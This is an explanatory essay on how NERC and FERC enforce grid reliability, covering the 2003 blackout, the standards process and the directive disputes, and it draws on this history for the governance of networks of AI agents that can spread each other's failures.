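# The Electric Reliability Organization as a Model for Supervising Networks of AI Agents

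## How interconnected systems fail together

The Electric Reliability Organization (ERO) is the single body that US law authorizes to write and enforce mandatory reliability rules for the high-voltage electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that grew out of the power industry's voluntary council, has been the ERO since 2006. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees it and approves its rules. Congress created this arrangement in 2005, two years after a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

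NERC deals with the high-voltage network, where many companies share the wires and a fault on one company's line can black out another company's customers. Most power cuts are local, as when a car hits a power pole and a street goes dark, and the local utility and the state handle those. Networks of AI agents, programs that act on one another's outputs across company boundaries, may also come to spread one company's faults to another company's customers. Engineers and lawyers have had decades to work on this problem on the grid.

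### Frequency and the balance of supply and demand

North American power stations produce alternating current, which completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, as FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains, so generators have to produce it at the instant customers use it. When customers draw more than the generators supply, the missing energy comes at first from the spinning turbines, which slow down and lower the frequency. A surplus speeds the turbines up and raises the frequency. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares this to a water tank that generators fill and customers drain, with the frequency as the water level.

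The generators in one interconnection, a large network that runs in step at a shared frequency, behave like one machine. North America has four interconnections: the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Québec, with only a few small direct-current ties between them. One reason utilities joined up was to share reserves, since a utility on its own needs enough standby plant to replace its largest generator. But joining up also exposes each utility to its neighbors' accidents. In an example from FERC's staff, a large generator in Kentucky suddenly stops, the frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators across the Eastern Interconnection raise their output a little to compensate. The first part of that response is automatic and takes a fraction of a second, before any operator can act.

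Because the frequency is practically the same everywhere in an interconnection, every operator can read the state of the whole from a local instrument. That leaves a practical problem. The Eastern and Western interconnections each contain many balancing authorities, the operators that match generation to demand within a metered area, and each needs to know whether a dip in frequency is its own to fix. For this they use a running figure called the area control error (ACE). In simplified form:

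$$\text{ACE} = (P_{\text{actual}} - P_{\text{scheduled}}) + \beta\,(f - 60)$$

*P* is the net power flowing out of the area to its neighbors, in megawatts (MW), and *f* is the frequency. The frequency bias, β, converts hertz into megawatts and is roughly proportional to the area's size. A negative result means the area is producing too little.

Suppose that area A loses a 1,000 MW generator, that A's other equipment responds to falling frequency at 5,000 MW per hertz, and that the rest of the interconnection, B, responds at 15,000. Together they make up the loss once the frequency has dropped by 1,000/20,000, or 0.05 Hz. B is now sending out 750 MW that nobody scheduled, but its bias term is 15,000 × (−0.05) = −750, so its error is zero. A is taking in 750 unscheduled megawatts and has a bias term of −250. Its error is −1,000 MW, exactly the generator that it lost. So B helps in the first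 seconds, and the duty to restore the balance falls on A. Neither needs a central controller to work this out, only the meters on the lines between them and the frequency. (The arithmetic comes out this neatly only when β matches an area's real response.)

However, frequency only shows whether total supply matches total demand. It does not show which lines the power flows through, so an interconnection can stay at 60 Hz while one of its lines overheats.

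### How an overload passes from line to line

Power on a grid divides among all the connected paths in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Operators generally cannot send it down a chosen path, because the devices that would steer it are too expensive for general use. They therefore relieve a crowded line mainly by turning some generators down and others up.

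When a power line carries too much current, it heats up, stretches and sags. If it sags close enough to a tree, current jumps across and causes a short circuit. Relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers, which take the line out of service. This protects the equipment, but the line's power immediately shifts to the remaining paths.

In a simple example, three identical lines carry 2,100 MW into a city, 700 MW each, and each has an emergency limit of 800 MW. One touches a tree and disconnects. The other two now carry 1,050 MW each, 1.5 times their previous load, and because heating rises with the square of the current, they heat 2.25 times as fast. One of them sags into an object below and disconnects, leaving the last line to carry the whole 2,100 MW. This is a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each loss overloads or disconnects further elements, and it can happen, as it does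 here, even when every relay works correctly.

Real cascades can also spread in other ways. Voltage can collapse when a line or generator that supported it goes offline. Generators can fall out of step with one another, and the network may then break into electrical islands, each with a surplus or shortage of power. Some of these problems develop within a few cycles (a few sixtieths of a second), so human operators have to do most of their work before anything goes wrong.

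Operators must follow the N-1 criterion, which requires them to run the system so that it would always survive the worst single contingency, meaning the sudden loss of a line, generator or other element. In the three-line example, the lines could physically carry 2,400 MW, but the operator may send only 1,600, because that is what any two of them can carry if the third fails. Leaving capacity idle in this way costs money every day. After a line fails, the operator has 30 minutes, according to the task force, to bring the system back within normal limits and make it ready for the next-worst loss. With two lines left, the safe total is 800 MW, so the operator must find another 800 MW of generation inside the city or, as a last resort, disconnect customers.

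Planners apply the same idea years ahead. NERC's *Standard TPL-001-4* lists the events that a planner has to simulate and sets a requirement for the results: "Cascading and uncontrolled islanding shall not occur." The standard allows smaller losses. In every category except P0, the undisturbed system, some generators may go down and the customers who depended on the failed element may lose power. Its successor, NERC's *TPL-001-5.1*, also requires planners to include known outages, so that they test the grid with some equipment already out for maintenance. According to Texas RE (2024), the body that enforces the standards in most of Texas, the newer version became enforceable in July 2023, and companies had until July 2025 to draw up plans for single points of failure in their protection systems, which are meant to contain failures but can fail themselves.

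Counting losses one at a time works only if elements fail separately, and often they do not. The task force said that several failures in one area are likely to be interdependent and that planners should have anticipated them. A single lightning strike can take out two lines that hang from the same towers, so some operators prepare for the loss of two elements at once (N-2). Wind, solar and battery plants are a newer case because they connect through power electronics. FERC's staff note that the way these plants are controlled puts them at greater risk of disconnecting together after one fault. A planner who treated each solar farm as a separate element would then badly underestimate the largest loss the system has to survive.

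### The chain of authority

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the 2005 provision that created the ERO, covers the "bulk-power system", which consists of the interconnected high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. It excludes local distribution. FERC describes local distribution and retail service as the business of the states.

| Body | What it does | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
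| FERC | Approves standards or sends them back, orders NERC to address particular matters, reviews penalties | Congress and the courts |
| NERC | Writes standards, assesses reliability, registers the companies that owe duties | FERC, within the United States |
| Six regional entities | Audit companies, look into disturbances, enforce the standards | NERC, with review by FERC |
| Reliability coordinators | Watch a wide area and can order other operators to act | Regional entities, for compliance |
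| Transmission operators and balancing authorities | Run a local network; match generation to demand | Reliability coordinators in real time, regional entities for compliance |
| Generator operators, and owners of plants and lines | Run and maintain equipment | The operators above them in real time, regional entities for compliance |

The organizations in the upper half of the table make and enforce rules, and those in the lower half run the grid from minute to minute. NERC does not switch lines or dispatch power stations, and FERC does not draft the standards. According to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, NERC develops a standard through an open process with the industry, FERC approves it or directs changes, and only then does it become binding. The industry thus supplies most of the technical knowledge, and the government can reject what it proposes.

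NERC keeps a registry that lists each company by function, such as transmission owner or generator operator. Each standard names the functions it applies to, so a company can look up its own duties. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, by First and Faugust (2025), both lawyers at FERC, puts the usual number of registered entities at 1,200 to 1,400, with a recent jump to more than 1,800 as FERC pushed NERC to register wind and solar plants. The paper also traces the design to the late 1990s, when NERC's predecessor borrowed heavily from the way the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees stock exchanges and dealers' associations, which police their own members.

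### Agents, and the question

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, services or other agents. For questions of supervision, this definition is more useful than the broader one in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), which includes any active software component, even the controller of a heating system. An agent network consists of many AI agents, often run by different firms, that exchange messages and depend on shared models and services. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might ask a supplier's agent for a quote, check the supplier with a credit-scoring service and then instruct a bank's payment agent. All three agents might run on a model from the same developer.

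Failures can spread through such a network in at least three ways. First, agents may share a model, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, even if they never exchange a message. One fault can disconnect many solar plants in a similar way. Second, agents may share a service, such as a search tool, an identity check or the data center that hosts the model. When it stops, every agent that depends on it stops or looks for a substitute, and if many choose the same substitute, they can overload it. Third, agents can pass errors to each other in messages. If the supplier's agent quotes a wrong figure and the purchasing agent accepts it, the payment agent sends the wrong sum.

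Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, directly compare AI systems with power grids. They divide an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to agents at the top, and distinguish errors that pass between agents from failures that travel up or down the layers. They expect upward failures to be more likely than downward ones, because each layer depends on those below it. They base this on the system's structure and offer no measurements, so the chapter is better evidence that these paths exist than of how often failures would follow each one.

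Darius and colleagues point out that the phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Bank supervision is a more familiar model for dealing with this risk than grid supervision. Its main tools are capital buffers, which let a bank absorb losses, and resolution, in which an authority takes over a failing bank and keeps its essential functions going. Both work mainly on the finances of individual firms. They would help pay for the damage an agent network did and keep an important provider running after it went bankrupt, but a well-capitalized firm could still pass on a bad message in a fraction of a second. Grid supervision starts from the equipment, with technical rules for what may connect, how everyone must operate while connected, and when something has to disconnect. What can grid supervision teach those who will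 have to oversee networks of AI agents?

Agent networks have no obvious counterpart to a grid's frequency, a single number that every operator can measure locally and that reflects the state of the whole system. It is also unclear whether the single element whose loss an agent network must survive should be one agent, one firm, or one model on which thousands of agents run. In another respect, agent networks may be easier to manage than a grid, because power spreads over every path open to it, whereas a message has a sender and a recipient, and a firm can refuse to deliver it.

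## The 2003 blackout and the law that followed

August 14, 2003, was a hot but ordinary summer day in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the high-voltage grid there, met a peak demand of 12,165 MW, well below its record of 13,299 MW. At 15:05 its grid still satisfied the N-1 criterion, and according to modeling by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, it could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies. About an hour later the grid was failing, and by 16:13 tens of millions of people had no power.

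### An afternoon without alarms

The first important loss came at 13:31, when Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generator near Cleveland, shut down as its operator tried to get more voltage support from it. The grid could withstand that loss, but FirstEnergy now had to import more power over its lines, and its operators did not run a study to find out which further loss the grid could not withstand.

At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. Operators relied on it for sounds and on-screen warnings whenever a line disconnected or a voltage left its normal range, and the system had no alarm to indicate that the software itself had failed. At 14:41 the server that ran the software failed too. Its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the company's IT staff, who restarted the main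 server by 15:08, saw its programs running and considered the job done. They did not ask the operators, who were unaware that the alarms had failed, whether the alarms were working again.

Over the next hour FirstEnergy lost four 345-kilovolt lines in and around the Cleveland-Akron area:

| Time | Line | Load when it disconnected, as a share of its emergency rating | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
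| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree, after earlier contacts from 14:27 on |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | Above 120% | A relay reading that resembled a short circuit |

The first three lines failed because trees had grown, over several years, into the space that FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear. All three lines were within their emergency ratings, and Harding-Chamberlin, at 44% of its rating, would not have sagged too far even in still air. NERC's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), assigned responsibility to the people and organizations in charge of clearing the trees.

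Several neighbors had some of the information that FirstEnergy lacked. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), used a state estimator, software that turns raw measurements into a consistent model of the grid so that operators can test the effect of further losses. Shortly after noon, the estimator gave a bad result because the model still showed an Indiana line in service after it had gone out. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model, and went to lunch, forgetting to switch the timer back on. When colleagues restarted it at about 14:40, the program failed again because a line in southern Ohio, monitored by another coordinator, was out of service. MISO's operators believed that line was in service until they telephoned to ask at 15:29. MISO had all its tools back at 16:04.

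American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, owned the other end of the Star-South Canton line. It called FirstEnergy at 14:32 and again at 15:19 to report that the line had briefly opened. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and answered that they saw no problem. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM, its own coordinator, to arrange a 350 MW cut in scheduled power transfers to relieve the line. Most such cuts were of 25 to 50 MW, so the operators stopped to check why this one was so large, and the line disconnected while they were discussing it. The cut would have done little good anyway because, by the task force's analysis, most of the power on that line was going to customers in the area, and the only real relief was to disconnect some of them.

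At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator finally told the IT staff that "we've got something seriously sick". A tree-trimming crew working nearby had seen the contact on the Hanna-Juniper line, but this did not help much, because the report that reached the control room at 15:45 named a different line, on which the operators could see power flowing.

By then the load had shifted onto the smaller 138-kilovolt lines, and 16 of these failed one after another, blacking out about 600 MW of customers in and around Akron. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could still have averted the wider blackout by disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers in the Cleveland-Akron area before 16:05:57. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand, and in the simulation it was barely enough, leaving the Sammis-Star line at 101% of its rating. FirstEnergy never declared an emergency, and its operators had not been trained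 on simulators to handle one. They would have had to black out a large part of two cities based on telephone calls that contradicted their own screens.

### Seven minutes

Until Sammis-Star disconnected, the failures came minutes apart. After that they came faster than anyone could respond, largely because of how certain backup relays worked. A relay of this type divides the voltage on a line by the current to get the apparent impedance:

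$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low *Z* normally indicates a fault. But a heavy overload on a weakened grid also lowers *Z*. If the voltage falls to 80% of normal while the current doubles, *Z* drops to 40% of its usual value, which may be low enough to open the breakers even though there is no fault. Backup relays are especially prone to this because engineers set them to detect faults well beyond their own line.

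Relays disconnected Sammis-Star this way, along with 13 other important lines in the next five minutes. All of these relays worked according to their settings. The task force estimated that without them the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for another 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for somebody to recognize the problem and disconnect customers. It could not be more precise because the time depended on the wind and on what stood under each span.

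The lines across Ohio and Michigan were out of service by 16:10:38, and half a second later Cleveland lost its last 345-kilovolt link to the east. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now draw power only the long way around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New Jersey, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW. Relays along the route responded to the surge as they would to a fault and opened the lines. By 16:10:45 the northeast had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, from which it had been importing power, and it had too little of its own. Within seconds it began to break into smaller islands. Most of them went dark, although most of New England and the Canadian Maritimes kept power.

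The blackout shut down 508 generating units at 265 power plants. It affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### Rules without force

NERC already had rules against much of this, and its investigators found seven violations. FirstEnergy committed four: it did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, did not warn its neighbors, did not use its analysis tools, and lacked monitoring equipment good enough to alert its operators. MISO committed two, by failing to notify other coordinators and by relying on outdated data. MISO and PJM shared the last one because they had no joint procedure for trouble near their common boundary.

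But NERC was a voluntary body. It could audit a company, but the company had no duty to correct the deficiencies found. FirstEnergy's regional council had never independently reviewed the voltage limits the company set for itself. The task force made 46 recommendations. The first, which it considered the most important, was that Congress make the rules mandatory and back them with penalties.

The task force wrote that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout. Its caution was justified, because NERC had no standard on trees. FirstEnergy cleared trees along its lines on a five-year cycle, as other utilities commonly did, and a specialist study for the investigation found its practices about average for the industry. A fine for breaking the rules of 2003 would have given the company a reason to fix its monitoring and report problems sooner, but not to cut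 down the trees. That would also have required a better rule, and the companies that voted on NERC's rules had been slow to tighten even the ones they knew were vague.

The voluntary system had relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. In the older industry, a utility typically owned the power plants, transmission lines and local wires in its territory. It did not compete with its neighbors, it needed their help when a generator failed, and its regulator let it charge customers for the cost of staying reliable. The same few utilities met regularly at council meetings, where a company that neglected its lines would have to face its neighbors.

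In the 1990s Congress and FERC opened the wholesale market to competition, which weakened each of these supports. Independent generators and power traders joined the grid, many without a territory or a regulator who guaranteed their costs. The task force pointed out that such companies spend money on reliability only if they expect it to pay. A company that leaves a margin idle for safety gives up power it could have sold, while everyone on the network benefits, including its rivals. Peer judgment also became suspect, because a utility that cited reliability in refusing to carry a competitor's power might be right or might be protecting its sales. The task force warned that competition would erode compliance and that reliability rules would serve as a "smokescreen" for keeping competitors out.

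Competition is a less convincing explanation of August 14 itself, however, because a monopoly could also have had stalled software and a forgotten timer. The blackout is much better evidence that voluntary audits had failed than of why they had failed. The task force left open the wider question of how restructuring and competition affect reliability, and recommended an independent study of it.

### A law drafted in advance

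By 2003 the plan for a mandatory system was several years old. First and Faugust trace it back through the industry's attempts to regulate itself. In 1962 utilities set up an informal committee to write voluntary operating guides for their connected networks. After a 1965 blackout in the Northeast, the industry followed the advice of the Federal Power Commission (FERC's predecessor) and in 1968 founded the National Electric Reliability Council, which became NERC. The council developed common criteria from those its members submitted, but compliance remained voluntary. By 1980 one of its committees was discussing whether the criteria should become rules.

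Competition gave the question some urgency. In 1997 the US Department of Energy set up a task force on reliability, and the council appointed its own panel. Both concluded that the rules had to be mandatory. That December, the council's panel proposed a self-regulating organization with authority to set and enforce standards, run by an independent board and overseen by government. The industry would supply the technical expertise, and the board and the government would keep the organization impartial.

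The model was the securities industry, where bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange required firms or individuals to register, punished those who broke the rules and heard their appeals. Within a year of setting up a committee to work out the change, the council had redesigned its board, its procedure for drafting standards and its enforcement program along these lines.

Agreeing on a bill took longer. The most contentious points were how much authority the regions should have and how to divide power between the states and the federal government. The council, its stakeholders and the Department of Energy merged several drafts, and on February 1, 1999, the council's board approved a consensus text. Its supporters included associations of private, public and cooperative utilities, independent generators and large industrial customers, as well as the energy trader Enron. Sponsors put the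 text into several bills to restructure the electricity industry, but none passed.

After the blackout, the task force told Congress to enact reliability provisions that were already pending in both houses. Congress did so on August 8, 2005, using the 1999 language almost verbatim. FERC issued its implementing rules in February 2006 and certified NERC as the ERO later that year.

The blackout therefore explains the timing of the law much more than its content. Congress already had a finished text with broad support, so it did not have to invent an institution after a disaster. But that text came largely from the organization that the law would empower, and many of the companies that would have to comply backed it. The task force had an institutional interest too, since FERC's chairman was a member and the bill enlarged FERC's powers.

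### The conditions for certification

Under section 215(c), FERC may certify an organization only if it is able to develop and enforce standards that provide "an adequate level of reliability". Its rules must also:

- make it independent of the grid's users, owners and operators, while giving stakeholders fair representation in the choice of directors and ensuring balanced decisions in its committees;
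- divide reasonable dues and fees equitably among end users, the people and businesses that consume the electricity;
- provide fair and impartial procedures for imposing penalties;
- offer reasonable notice, a chance for public comment, due process and a balance of interests when it develops standards;
- provide for steps to gain recognition in Canada and Mexico.

Under the first condition, the body must be independent of the industry but also give the industry a fair say. NERC meets these competing requirements at different levels. Its board consists of independent trustees and NERC's chief executive, and a committee of members' representatives elects the independent trustees. Membership is free and open to anyone with an interest in the grid's reliability. The members fall into 12 sectors, ranging from private utilities and independent generators to small customers and governments. Industry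 experts do much of the technical work in committees below the board. One of these committees checks whether NERC follows its own rules of procedure and can hear disputes between NERC and the regional entities.

NERC's independence also depended on how it was funded. At the time of the task force's report, it had $13 million a year, from dues that companies paid to ten regional councils. The task force thought this made it hard for NERC to act forcefully against the companies that ultimately paid for it. Under the new law, NERC submits a budget to FERC every year for approval and recovers the cost through charges that end up on customers' bills. Customers paid before as well, since companies passed their dues on to them, but a company can no longer pressure NERC by threatening to withhold its dues. NERC's own budget has since grown to more than $100 million a year.

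The condition about Canada and Mexico exists because the grid crosses national borders. FERC's authority ends at the border, but the Eastern Interconnection extends well into Canada, and the 2003 blackout reached Ontario. Canadian authorities have set up parallel arrangements that recognize NERC, so that companies on both sides of a cross-border line can work to compatible standards.

### What Congress left out

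The law excludes local distribution equipment, but not always the company that owns it. FERC held in its 2006 rules that a local distribution company can still be a "user" of the bulk-power system. If it is one, it must follow the standards that apply to users. NERC applies its standards mostly to equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, but FERC decided in 2007 that the bulk-power system, as Congress defined it, includes more than that. FERC put off deciding how much more.

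Congress also did not let NERC or FERC use section 215 to make anyone build a power plant or a transmission line, or to enforce a standard for how much generating capacity a region must have. That limit would have made little difference in 2003, because Ohio had enough lines for the day's demand until trees took them out of service. It matters a great deal in a region that is short of power plants, where NERC can assess the shortage and publish a warning, but the states and the companies decide whether to build.

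## Who writes the rules: FERC orders and NERC drafts

NERC had no standard on trees in 2003, but it now has FAC-003, which requires owners of transmission lines to manage the vegetation along them. First and Faugust report that trees have still caused outages in the two decades since Congress passed the law, but that none became a cascade. The worst, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. They leave open whether the standard prevented cascades or the grid has been lucky.

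FERC must approve NERC's rules but cannot amend their text. Industry volunteers do most of the drafting, and the companies that must comply vote on the result. This works well enough when everyone wants the same rule, but FERC and NERC have spent much of the past twenty years settling what happens when there is disagreement.

### From request to approval

FERC's *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010) sets out the process as it stood that year, and the main steps are still the same:

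1. Someone submits a standard authorization request, which describes the proposed rule and gives the reasons for it.
2. NERC posts the request for public comment. Its Standards Committee decides whether to go ahead and, if so, appoints a drafting team of industry volunteers.
3. The team posts a draft, answers the comments, runs field tests where necessary and revises the text.
4. A ballot pool of companies and other interested parties votes. The draft needs a two-thirds majority, weighted by segment of the industry.
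5. NERC's board decides whether to adopt the standard and file it with FERC.
6. FERC reviews it.

The weighting prevents the most numerous kind of company from outvoting the rest. In simplified form, NERC calculates the share of yes votes in each segment and averages those shares. Suppose 90 of 100 transmission owners vote yes, along with 10 of 20 generators and 4 of 10 large customers. That is 80% of the individual votes, but the average of 90%, 50% and 40% is 60%, so the draft fails. A large company cannot gain extra votes in a segment by enrolling its subsidiaries, because a company and its affiliates share one vote in each segment, as NERC (2026) reminded voters in August.

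Under the 2010 rules, a single negative vote with reasons forced a second ballot. If the draft failed that ballot, the project ended, and anyone who wanted to continue had to start again with a new request. A team can now revise a failed draft and put it to another vote. Drafts still fail, sometimes by a wide margin. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2025), a record kept for its own members, lists 32% support for a November 2025 draft that would have required detailed simulation models for studying wind, solar and battery plants.

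### The four responses

FERC must decide whether each proposed standard is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". Congress took this test from older parts of the Federal Power Act that had nothing to do with reliability, so FERC had to work out what it meant for a rule about relays or trees near power lines. In Order 672 (2006), FERC said that a standard must pursue a stated reliability goal by technically sound means and make clear who must comply and how compliance will be judged. A standard need not represent best practice, and NERC may consider cost. But NERC may not propose a "lowest common denominator" standard, a compromise based on the least effective practice in North America, if that practice leaves the grid poorly protected.

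The law also requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard, but forbids it to defer to NERC on how the standard affects competition. The exception reflects the 2003 task force's fear that companies would use reliability as a pretext to shut out rivals, and those companies employ the experts who draft NERC's standards.

"Due weight" is harder to define, but in practice it depends on how well NERC argues for a standard. FERC decided in Order 672 that due weight does not create a presumption in NERC's favor, so NERC still has to justify each standard. In 2010 FERC added that unless NERC explains its technical reasoning, there is "nothing in the record for the Commission to give due weight to".

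FERC set out its possible responses in Order 693 (2007), which dealt with the first 107 standards that NERC proposed as the ERO. It can:

- approve a standard;
- approve it and also direct NERC to modify it;
- ask for more information;
- remand it, which means disapproving it and returning it to NERC for further work.

FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards, asked for more information about the other 24, and remanded none. But it ordered changes to 56 of the 83, in more than 330 directives. One commenter objected that the law does not provide for conditional approval. FERC replied that approving a standard and ordering changes to it were independent actions, and that it was ordering the changes under section 215(d)(5), which lets it order NERC to submit a new or modified standard on "a specific matter".

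This largely explains why FERC came to rely mainly on directives. A remand leaves the grid without the new rule while NERC reworks it. If FERC instead approves the standard and issues a directive, the flawed rule takes effect at once and NERC fixes it later. A remand also covers the whole proposal, even when FERC objects to only part of it. In 2020, for example, FERC agreed with NERC about retiring one requirement of a standard but not another. It had to send the whole proposal back because the law requires a remand whenever FERC disapproves a standard "in whole or in part".

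FERC can remand only what NERC has filed, but it can issue a directive on a new subject. It has used directives to make NERC write standards on geomagnetic disturbances (solar storms that drive stray currents through power lines), physical attacks on important sites, and supply chain security risks. First and Faugust infer that FERC acts on its own initiative when a threat is serious and FERC doubts that NERC will address it in time.

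From January 2007 through March 2016, FERC issued 819 directives on standards across 76 orders. Up to 2025, it had remanded only three standards, three interpretations of standards and one definition.

FERC maintains that it does not dictate text, because NERC may always propose an equally effective alternative. But its directives can be very detailed. Order 901, issued in October 2023, covers plants that connect through inverters, which convert the direct current from a solar panel or battery into alternating current. The order names four broad concerns, but First and Faugust count more than sixty directives in it. Although both work for FERC, they concede that guidance of this kind "necessarily drives potential solutions".

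### A directive voted down

Companies had complained for years that FERC's directives were too prescriptive and that answering them took experts away from their regular jobs. Meanwhile, FERC was losing patience. In 2007 NERC had estimated that most standards would take 12 months to develop and complicated ones 15. The average was 21.7 months, and three years after Order 693 NERC had responded to only about 15% of its directives.

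The dispute reached its peak over FAC-008, a standard on facility ratings. A rating is the most power that equipment can safely carry, and a line's rating is that of its lowest-rated component. If a line's wires can carry 1,000 MW but a switch at one end can carry only 800 MW, the line's rating is 800 MW. In Order 693, FERC directed NERC to make owners identify the limiting component and, for critical facilities, report how much the rating would rise if that component no longer set the limit. In this example, the owner would have to name the switch and, if the line were critical, report a gain of 200 MW.

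FERC argued that neighboring operators needed this information to judge how close a circuit was to its limits. Several companies replied that the extra capacity was a commercial matter, of interest mainly to those who wanted to send more power over the line. FERC rejected this objection, pointing out that the rule would not force anyone to buy a new switch. Nobody asked for a rehearing, so the directive became final.

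A drafting team wrote the requirement into a revised standard. In November 2008 the draft passed its ballot with 70.01%, but some negative votes came with reasons, so NERC had to hold a second ballot. Some voters again raised the commercial objection. The team answered that it had to carry out a final directive whatever it or the industry thought of the benefits, unless the change would harm reliability. In December the draft got only 57.37%. NERC carries every vote over to the second ballot unless the voter changes it, so some supporters must have changed their votes. The project ended, and in January 2009 the Standards Committee posted a request for a new version without the disputed requirement.

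Slightly more than a third of the weighted vote could block a federal order. FERC also saw that a drafting team that disagreed with a directive could write a standard that ignored it, and the ballot pool could approve that standard. NERC's board would then have to choose between filing an inadequate draft and filing nothing. In March 2010 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose rules that would let NERC comply with directives.

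NERC and the trade associations asked for a rehearing. They argued that FERC was taking over the content of standards, contrary to the intent of Congress, and leaving NERC no room to use its expertise. FERC denied the request, saying that NERC had discretion over how it responded to a directive but "not in whether the ERO will affirmatively respond". A company that thinks a directive is wrong can ask FERC to reconsider and then go to court, but it cannot wait and vote the directive down in a ballot.

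FERC had the better legal argument. If NERC only had to consider a directive, as some of the companies argued, section 215(d)(5) would give FERC little more than the right to make suggestions. The companies' complaint that FERC's directives were too detailed was more convincing, because a drafting team with a deadline has a strong incentive to adopt whatever FERC has described rather than prove that its own idea is just as good.

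### Rule 321 and the ride-through standard

NERC's answer was Rule 321, which FERC approved in 2011. If the ordinary process does not produce a draft that responds to a directive, NERC's board can:

- send the draft back to the Standards Committee with instructions;
- hold a technical conference and then put the draft to a vote that needs only 60%;
- tell the Standards Committee or NERC's own staff to prepare a draft that complies.

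The facility-ratings standard would have failed even under the lower threshold, because it fell short of 60%. The rule's force comes from the option of a draft from NERC's staff, which means a blocking minority can delay a standard but cannot be sure of stopping it.

The board did not use the rule for thirteen years. Over the following decade, NERC worked through FERC's directives and had dealt with 773 of the 819 by March 2016. FERC also invited NERC to remove requirements that did little for reliability. NERC retired 34 of these in 2013, and FERC withdrew 41 of its outstanding directives at the same time.

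The conflict returned with Order 901, which included a directive on ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Many solar and wind plants had disconnected, or briefly stopped feeding power, after faults that the grid should have absorbed easily. NERC's draft, PRC-029, required plants to ride through such faults. It failed several ballots in 2024 because voters disagreed about how broadly to exempt existing plants whose hardware would be prohibitively expensive to bring into compliance.

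With FERC's deadline approaching, the board invoked Rule 321 for the first time. NERC held a technical conference in September, the drafters refined the text, and the new version passed its ballot. The board adopted it without having to impose its own draft, and NERC filed it in early November. FERC approved it in July 2025. The board invoked Rule 321 again that year to improve the cold-weather standards.

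The ballots were an obstacle, but the owners who voted no had a real problem with old equipment, and the conference gave the drafters a chance to address it before the standard took effect. They did not settle everything, since NERC soon began revising PRC-029. NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary RRS 312* (2026) shows that the revised version passed in July 2026 with 88.12% approval, though NYSRC itself voted no.

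NERC changed its rules again in 2023. Rule 321 applies only when FERC has issued a directive, but the board can now also order a standard on its own initiative "in extraordinary circumstances" if the stakeholder process fails to produce one. NERC also stopped requiring its process to stay accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that certifies procedures for writing standards. FERC had worried as early as 2006 that an ANSI process might be too slow. It accepted both changes because stakeholders would still take part, and it repeated its concern about the pace of the work.

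### Data centers in 2026

The latest case concerns computational load, the electricity demand of information technology equipment at sites such as data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Since 2022, NERC had been studying events in which these sites suddenly disconnected from the grid in ways that planning studies had not predicted.

NERC started with measures that did not need a new standard. It set up a task force in 2024 and issued an alert with a questionnaire in September 2025. In April 2026, its board approved a more urgent alert, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). The alert listed "essential actions" for modeling, studying and operating these loads and asked recipients what they had done in response. But it went to grid companies such as transmission owners and reliability coordinators, because NERC's registry had no category for the data centers themselves.

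By then NERC had decided that it needed binding rules. In March 2026 its Standards Committee authorized a request, and NERC told FERC that it planned to file the first standards by the end of the year and more in 2027. On July 16, FERC agreed with this plan and made it compulsory in its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), saying that the matter needed more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could offer. NERC had to file the first standards and any new definitions by December 31, 2026, and FERC expected the changes to the registry by the same date. A plan for the next phase is due by March 1, 2027.

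FERC's order set the same deadline NERC had already chosen for itself, but it changed what a "no" vote could achieve. Once FERC had issued a directive, NERC's board could use Rule 321 if the draft failed, without having to show that the circumstances were extraordinary.

The companies also had to agree on which data centers the rules should cover. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), by an engineer at the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, describes how the proposed criteria changed. In April NERC proposed to register sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more. In August it raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts and limited registration to sites that mainly house computing equipment. Texas has its own threshold of 75 MW for all types of large loads.

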